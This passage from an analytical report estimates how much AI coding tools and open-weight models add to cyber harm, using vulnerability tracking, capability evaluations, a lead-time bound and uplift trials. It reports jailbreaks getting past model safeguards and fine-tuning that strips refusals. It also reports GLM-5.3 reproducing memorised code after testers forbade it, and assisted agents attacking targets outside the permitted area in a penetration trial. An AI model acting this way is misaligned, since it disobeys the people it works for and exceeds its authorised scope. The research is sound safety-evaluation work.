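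The tracker's final step removes many false positives, but it examines only commits that carry an AI sign, so it misses cases where git blame pointed to the wrong commit and that commit had no sign. Georgia Tech SSLab reports in its code repository that an initial screen has a precision of about 80%. An agent then investigates the remaining cases more thoroughly. Neither the repository's description nor the method page gives an error rate for the final verdict, and the team does not appear to have published a paper on the method.

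### What the tracker has counted

By 20 March 2026 the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classes 14 of them as critical and 25 as high in severity, and dates about 18 to 2025. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* counts 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. Together with the 2025 cases, these add up to the 74 confirmed by 20 March, so the March figure covers less than three weeks. The team linked 27 of March's 35 cases to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Aether and Cursor. As of June, the dashboard's latest count was still the one from 24 March, with 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

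The steep rise came partly because people were using the tools more, so it does not show that AI-written code became less secure. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that in projects with at least one commit that carried an AI sign, the share of such commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Vulnerability disclosures in general also rose in 2026. A few projects can also dominate the count. Five of the ten newest cases on the dashboard of 24 March were in one AI assistant, OpenClaw.

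According to a project file, *Vibe Security Radar* also changed its method, replacing a vote among three models with a single model that has access to the code history. Monthly counts are comparable only if the team reanalyzed the older advisories with the new method.

### Choosing the denominator

The 78 cases make up 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories. But only 24% of those advisories, about 11,240, had a fix that the tracker could follow. The other 76% could not have become cases no matter who wrote the code. The 78 cases make up 0.7% of the traceable advisories. Even this figure covers only software with a public history, because the tracker can't examine closed-source products.

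Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits. He said that if AI were responsible for only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, AI-generated code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code, which he did not find credible. He attributed the low count to blind spots in detection.

Blind spots lower the count, but much of the gap comes from the denominator. The 4% is 24 times as large as 0.17% but only about six times as large as 0.7%. The 4% also describes code from early 2026, while many vulnerabilities published that spring were in older code. If the flawed lines date, on average, from a time when AI tools signed 1% of commits, and signed commits are as likely to be flawed as others, then 1% of traceable vulnerabilities should lead back to a signed commit. That is not far from the 0.7% observed. The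 low count is therefore poor evidence either that AI-written code is unusually safe or that the tracker misses most cases.

Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers removed most traces of AI tools, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI-written code caused all 300, the tracker detected about one in fifteen.

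OpenClaw is an extreme case, and the tracker may miss far less in projects where people write most of the code. If it missed nothing outside OpenClaw, the total would be 300 cases there plus 54 elsewhere, or 354, which is 4.8 times the confirmed count. One project could therefore account for nearly all of the lower estimate, and the higher estimate depends on an assumption about how often other developers remove signs of AI use. A better estimate would come from taking a random sample of vulnerabilities without such signs and asking the developers how they wrote the code.

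### Tools that sign their work and models that don't

Claude Code accounts for a large share of the cases partly because it is popular and partly because its commits are easy to identify. It adds itself as co-author to every commit it produces, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which collected 7.8 million such commits. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

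Khosravani and Mockus measured how much the number of commits attributed to AI depends on the sign used to identify them, in a census of more than 180 million code repositories. Searching for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits, and adding the signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. A flaw rate that used one sign to count flaws and the other to count commits could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30. Copilot's settings file appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, but the census found traces of it in only 843 commits, because projects often merge its work in a way that erases the signature. Vibe Security Radar recovers some of these cases by trying to undo such merges.

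The problem is worse for open-weight models. The tracker recognises 40 tools, but identifying the tool does not necessarily identify the model. Aider, for example, marks commits with its own name, but it can run either a closed or an open-weight model. If a programmer runs a model on her own machine and pastes its answer into her editor, the commit looks handwritten. The absence of open-weight cases in the tracker therefore does not show whether these models have introduced no vulnerabilities or hundreds.

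Epidemiologists call this misclassified exposure. It hides the open-weight cases by putting them in the human group, which also distorts the comparison for every other tool. In the following invented example, only the closed tool signs its commits.

| Who wrote the component | Components | Vulnerable | True flaw rate | Group in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tool | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | AI |
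| Open-weight model, run locally | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | Human |
| Programmer, by hand | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | Human |

The closed tool has 1.5 times the flaw rate of hand-written code, and the open-weight model has twice the rate. But the group recorded as "human" has 80 flaws in 3,000 components, or 2.7%, so AI-written code seems only 1.13 times as likely to be vulnerable. If programmers had written everything by hand, there would have been 80 flaws instead of 110. The true excess fraction is therefore 27%, but an analyst working from the records would report 3%.

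The error can reverse the result. If the open-weight model's flaw rate were 6%, the "human" group would have 100 flaws in 3,000 components, or 3.3%. The closed tool, at 3%, would then look safer than people, although its flaw rate is actually 50% higher than theirs.

Georgia Tech is building models that recognise AI-written code by how it names variables, structures functions and handles errors. These models could find unsigned AI-written code, which might reduce the problem. But an estimate for open-weight models depends on telling one model's style from another's, which is harder.

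### A flaw traced to AI is not always a flaw caused by AI

Even a perfect trace shows only who wrote the faulty code. In one case from the dashboard, Claude Code wrote vulnerable code for a program called Anchorr. The flaw let any user of a linked chat server plant a malicious script in a menu and steal the program's passwords and keys. The developer might have made the same cross-site scripting mistake when coding by hand.

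The tracker doesn't measure the relative risk, which is how likely AI-written code is to be vulnerable compared with the code people would have written in its place. The number of the 78 cases that AI added depends on this ratio. If the two are equally likely to be vulnerable, the expected number of added cases is zero, even though all 78 traces are correct. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable, the expected number is a third of the cases, or 26. If it is 0.8 times as likely, people would have produced about 98 vulnerabilities writing the same software, so AI prevented about 20. These figures assume that people would have written the same software by hand, which is unlikely to be true of every vibe-coded program.

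### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

To measure the relative risk, researchers need to compare flaws per unit of AI-written code with flaws per unit of human-written code that does similar work in similar projects. Both kinds of code must also have been public for equally long, because people will have had more time to find flaws in older code.

Scans of AI-written code alone don't provide an estimate of the security harm that open-weight models add. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned public files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. Weakness rates were 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript, so the mix of languages alone could make one tool look worse than another. The rate also depends on whether files or whole programs are counted. If 12% of files have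 a flaw and flaws are independent, a program of 20 files has a 92% chance of containing at least one.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to identify AI-written code in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 changes linked to CVEs. AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Comparing vulnerabilities per line would therefore make AI-written code look safer than it is. The study also found that some types of weakness were overrepresented in AI-written code, and that nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects.

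In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with similar human-written code from the same repositories. They identified 19,816 files by searching for comments in which developers credited a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each piece of AI-written code with up to two human-written pieces in the same language, from a nearby folder and of similar length. The human code had to predate the project's first visible use of AI, which lowers the risk that it includes unmarked AI code. Differences between matched pieces were much smaller than laboratory studies had suggested, and those in security varied by language. However, developers who openly credit a model may be more careful than average, and the human code is always older.

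The search terms included Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, so comments can reveal some use of open-weight models. But a comment that credits DeepSeek doesn't show whether the developer ran the model locally or used the company's website.

The most direct evidence on authorship comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a program that logs their work with coding agents and records who wrote each line. They ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit and counted the warnings that appeared and those that disappeared. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two counts.

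| How developers worked | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrote all the code | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Person and agent both wrote code | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agent wrote over 99% of the code | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many warnings per line as human-only commits. Commits written jointly by a developer and an AI introduced about as many as human-only commits, and slightly fewer after subtracting the warnings that each kind removed. This suggests that the developer's involvement matters a good deal, although developers may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects.

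The factor of 3.8 is a weak basis for estimating added vulnerabilities. One rule produced 33% of the new warnings. It flags projects that refer to an outside build component by a label whose contents can change, a real weakness that seldom leads to a CVE. The average across all three groups is 0.13, so vibe-coded commits can account for at most a few percent of the added lines, although they make up 41% of sessions. Most of the lines came from human-only commits, and if some of those lines were bulk imports or machine-generated files, the human rate is too low. About 16% of sessions came from the logging company's own repository.

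By contrast, studies of ordinary bugs suggest that AI agents introduce them less often than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to their origins and found that a smaller share of commits introduced bugs in agents' pull requests than in people's. Khosravani and Mockus looked at the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Agents had written that commit 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of all commits would predict. Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence, because 15% to 46% of recent commits were missing from their data. Their measure also leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves. Ordinary bugs are also an imperfect guide to security flaws, which are easier to overlook.

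None of these studies pairs each piece of AI-written code with human-written code that performs the same function, a gap that *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) identifies in repository research generally. They also don't compare open-weight with closed models. Session logs are the most promising way to do so, because they can record which model wrote a line even when the commit carries no signature. Baumann and colleagues already use the logged model to calculate what each session cost. With enough sessions from locally run models, researchers could compare flaw rates for open-weight models, closed models and people within the same projects, then track which flaws become published vulnerabilities.

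## Tests of attack capability in open and closed models

Researchers can study attacker use without waiting for real attacks by giving a model a vulnerability to exploit or a simulated network to break into, leaving it to work alone, and recording how far it gets. Running the same tests on open and closed models gives the open–closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. These tests measure only capability, the first link in the chain that leads to loss, but they can show roughly when a capability became available to anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model.

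### Four to seven months behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models, has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute compared two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

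Part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability or attacking a website. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although eight tasks are too few to show much about the expert level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

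The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber ability even at release.

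AISI estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been more than seven months.

AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a successful run doesn't mean the model could break into a well-defended firm. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

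The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full-length run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with either Opus model. These savings matter to an attacker who makes thousands of attempts, but for a single intrusion even $85 is far less than a skilled person would charge for 20 hours' work.

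The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and its reports measure Chinese models against American ones. But it ran the weights on its own servers, reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, and found the same cyber lag as the British institute found on its narrow tasks.

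CAISI later described GLM-5.3, the August 2026 successor to GLM-5.2, as about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, but its index measures general ability rather than cyber ability.

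| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | None given; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
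| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber tests | Leading American systems | About 4 months |

A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it in CAISI's tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind and still score less than half as high as the leader because the leading models had improved so much in those months.

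The lag can also shrink without open-weight models catching up. On Epoch's index, the gap between open and closed models has averaged 8 points. With a four-month lag, that implies the leading models gained about 2 points a month. If they began to gain 4 points a month and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to two months. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

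The next open-weight release made part of that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of the model, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

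### What GLM-5.3 could do

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks. Z.AI says the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. A high score helps Z.AI sell its services, so results from outsiders are more useful.

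The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes how Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested GLM-5.3 and its predecessor on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points per task for what an exploit achieves when the grading tool runs it. GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The records showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks it had never submitted anything to the grading tool. The institute changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and ran both GLM models again.

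| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold with no change to its weights. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release, since attackers can adjust the settings for as long as they like. Even without such a mishap, scores vary between testers. GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% and 21% in Japan, 21.4% with CAISI and 24% in the joint British and American test. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, but it counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

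At list prices, the Japanese test of GLM-5.3 cost about $16.57 per task. The institute notes that V8 ran on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and that the model may have seen published fixes or exploits for these vulnerabilities during training.

The episode also shows how quickly such findings go out of date. On 2 October the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 by then.

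Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models and so benefits from interest in their dangers, planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

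A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, which helps it find a flaw that a tester has planted. This would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original, which is the kind an attacker usually needs. Tests with planted flaws may therefore exaggerate what a model could do against real software. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code this way, so the exaggeration may partly cancel when open and closed models are compared, but there is no guarantee that it cancels exactly.

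GLM-5.3 nearly matched a leading closed model in one comparison but fell far behind another in a second. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. In Irregular's simulated attacks, which require many dependent steps, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate round with somewhat different scenarios. The two comparisons used different closed models as well as different tests, but the results fit AISI's finding that open-weight models trail further in long attacks than in narrow tasks.

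Epoch AI, which does not sell a model, tested GLM-5.3 on software then in use. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had the model study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in its Firefox browser. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

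The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each version. It spent around $100,000 more on Google Chrome without success, although Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. A criminal group would have to pay some of the preparation costs, but could then reuse the work for later versions.

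To calculate marginal harm from this experiment, an analyst would also need to know what the same attack costs with a guarded closed model or a hired expert. Ament and colleagues say that such attacks used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to leading models. This suggests that the saving is large but doesn't show how large.

### Abilities that closed models refuse to use

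CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of closed models before measuring their abilities, so that refusals would not lower the scores. This is the right way to compare abilities, but an ordinary customer cannot switch the safeguards off, so the relevant comparison for a criminal is between an open-weight model and a closed model with those safeguards on.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused no offensive cyber tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the benchmark with it. An attacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more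 capable closed model.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic sells closed models with safeguards in competition with Z.AI, so this finding supports its commercial position. The company also knows its own defences well and may already have blocked the techniques it chose to test, which would make the comparison too favourable to Claude. Its finding that a freely downloadable model is nearly as good as Mythos at building exploits is less convenient for the company and therefore more believable.

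Safeguards also vary among closed models. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of the weakness in safeguards has little to do with open weights. Epoch ran its Firefox experiment through commercial providers, including Z.AI itself, and none blocked or refused anything. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. The providers could have monitored the work, as a closed model's provider can. If they had, an attacker would have needed to run GLM-5.3 on private hardware, and the cost and effort of doing so is the part of the barrier that remains after the weights are published.

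### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 used the models more or less as Z.AI released them, but an attacker with money can train a downloaded model further. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

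They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, until it almost never refused a request. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, using puzzles from security competitions for the hacking. They kept the professional-level puzzles out of training for the final test, which also included five simulated networks.

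The modified model was then compared with three open-weight models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. This version of o3 represented the most that an attacker might get out of the model by evading its safeguards.

The modified gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. Another open-weight model usually scored about as well as the unmodified version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might slightly increase attackers' biological capabilities but would not substantially advance the frontier in either field. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

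The comparison with open-weight models was stricter than necessary because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The researchers therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with its rivals and, if anything, overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with o3 was too lenient because the public could use o3 only with its safeguards on. gpt-oss could be weaker than o3 without safeguards and still give attackers something new. Falling below the "High" level shows that a model's total danger is limited, but not how much danger it adds.

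OpenAI chose the attacker, the training and the danger level for tests of its own product, which it was deciding whether to release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped with some of the biology tests. The scores are now out of date. In 2025 the researchers wrote that leading models struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish, but a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

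CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, and AISI did not try to improve the performance of the models it tested, so both sets of results may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Repeating OpenAI's procedure on a new release and on the best older open-weight model, with the same budget for each, would give a fairer estimate of what the release adds.

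### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The case is useful because developers rarely report how a model would have scored without filtering. Unfiltered, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The remaining gain presumably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. This supports Casper and colleagues' doubt about whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive security skills.

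In the earlier example, a new open-weight model raises an imaginary intruder's yearly damage from $440,000 to $500,000, and filtering is assumed to avoid $50,000 of that $60,000 increase. If damage rose in proportion to the score on Moonshot's test, filtering would avoid only about $10,000. But damage may not rise in proportion, because the missing points might represent the few hard steps on which a real attack depends, or steps that an attacker could easily look up.

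Moonshot benefits from appearing both responsible and capable, and a modest drop from a very high score helps it appear to be both. Outsiders can test the released model but not the unfiltered one, so they have to rely on Moonshot's figure for the size of the drop. One test also can't show whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by training the model further, which OpenAI's procedure would measure.

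### From a lag to a limit on added harm

If a release only gives attackers an ability some months before they would have had it anyway, the harm it adds is limited to what they do with it in those months. Let L be the number of months by which the release brings the ability forward, hₜ the expected harm in month t with the release, and cₜ the expected harm in the same month without it. If harm is the same in both cases once the L months are over, then

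marginal harm = (h₁ − c₁) + (h₂ − c₂) + … + (h_L − c_L)

Attacks that the release does not affect appear in both h and c and cancel out, so the total can't exceed the losses from attacks that involve the model during the window. This lead-time bound is convenient because it does not require estimating c, the harm that nobody observes.

The imaginary intruder causes an extra $60,000 of damage a year with the new model, or $5,000 a month. If the release makes the new model available four months earlier, it adds $20,000 of damage, and if seven months earlier, $35,000. An analyst who knew only the total damage he caused while using the model would get an upper limit of $167,000 for four months. That is more than eight times the true figure, because he would have caused most of the damage with his old model anyway.

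The open–closed lag is the right value of L only when the developer of the most capable closed model publishes its weights on the first day. Without that release, attackers would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which takes four to seven months at the 2026 pace. For a release that is itself catching up, such as GLM-5.3, L is the time until the next open-weight model of equal ability. Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights at the end of August, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Ament and colleagues cite early results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they tested. If so, GLM-5.3 made the ability available about ten weeks earlier, which is worth about $11,500 to the intruder.

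Mythos could already do much the same as GLM-5.3 in April, but Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, so Mythos did not shorten the wait for criminals or anyone else. Its existence therefore does not show that GLM-5.3 added nothing. As long as the closed equivalents stay well guarded, the window closes only when another developer publishes similar weights, someone steals a closed model, or its safeguards fail. If none of these would have happened, the window never closes and the intruder's extra $60,000 recurs every year. A commentary in Lawfare foresees a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. If that will happen whatever any single developer does, the window is finite, but showing that it is short also requires an estimate of when.

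The bound also fails if the release changes what happens after the window. Other developers can study or build on published weights, so one release may lead to the next several coming sooner. The ten weeks between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be too short a window, since the second model might have come later without the first. Break-ins during the window can also cause losses long afterwards, although an analyst can account for these by assigning each loss to the month of the break-in. As in other comparisons with rivals, the estimates for individual releases can all be small while total harm keeps rising.

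Defenders may also use the extra months to prepare. AISI describes the open–closed lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If a release cuts that work short, attackers will find more unpatched flaws even after the window has closed, so the bound will be too low. But the published fixes can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed.

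Even when the bound holds, it limits only the excess fraction, not the etiologic fraction, because the model may have helped with many attacks that would otherwise have happened a little later. A short window may also still allow substantial harm, since the six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 defeated were all released in less than six weeks.

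## Human trials of help to attackers

Capability tests run a model on its own, so they don't show how much it helps a person. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a good answer, and an expert may already know the answer. An uplift trial measures the help directly. Researchers set all participants the same task, give a randomly chosen group access to a model, and compare that group's results with the others'.

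Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model differ from those who don't. In NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest, 120 teams with AI agents competed against 958 human-only teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls the results a controlled dataset, but the teams chose whether to use an agent, and teams that can set up a good agent may also be better at hacking. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, apart from chance, so a gap too large for chance to explain is evidence that the model caused it.

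Trials can still go wrong after proper random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that control participants may use a model without permission, which usually makes uplift look smaller than it is, and that developers may update a model partway through a study, so that participants receive different help.

### Penetration testing with and without a model

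*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial of a modern coding agent in penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of this work, paid each 1,000 yuan (about $150), and matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by experience. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use the agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any language model.

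Each participant had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same simulated network, starting from a single address. The network had a public-facing zone and three internal zones that participants could reach only by breaking through from outside. The researchers checked each reported weakness against the evidence, and experts gave it 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

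| Outcome | With the model | Without a model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both a higher score and more findings, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The share of participants who got results inside the network was 65% with the model and 15% without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. If we treat the participants as independent, an approximate 95% interval for this difference is 20 to 70 points. The model clearly helped, but we can estimate only roughly how much. The relative risk is 65/15, or 4.3, so about three quarters of the successes with the model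 would not have happened within eight hours without it.

The trial doesn't show who gained most, because Yu and colleagues do not break the results down by experience. Such small subgroups would have given very uncertain answers anyway. Thirteen of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience, and only one was at the lowest of the four levels. The highest individual score was 158, from someone working without a model, while the highest in the group with a model was 135.

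The agent alone scored higher than the average assisted participant but never reached the internal network. It kept attacking one web program, while one participant in the same position told the agent to try another, which gave access to the network. Human direction may explain why that participant got in, but a single run of the agent alone is weak evidence because seven of the 20 assisted participants also failed to reach the network. At that rate, a single run would fail about a third of the time even if human direction added nothing.

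Because the trial used only one network, its result is also less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. Of the 13 assisted participants who got inside, 12 entered through the same vulnerable program. Without that program on the network, the gap between the groups might have been much smaller.

### Weaker results from earlier models

A larger trial by the research institute RAND, commissioned by the UK's AISI, found much less uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. Half had access to closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the others had no AI.

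Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest attack, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so the models may have helped mainly by getting them started. In NeuroGrid, elite teams appeared to benefit most, but that comparison was not randomised. Its teams also used agents, whereas RAND's participants used chatbots.

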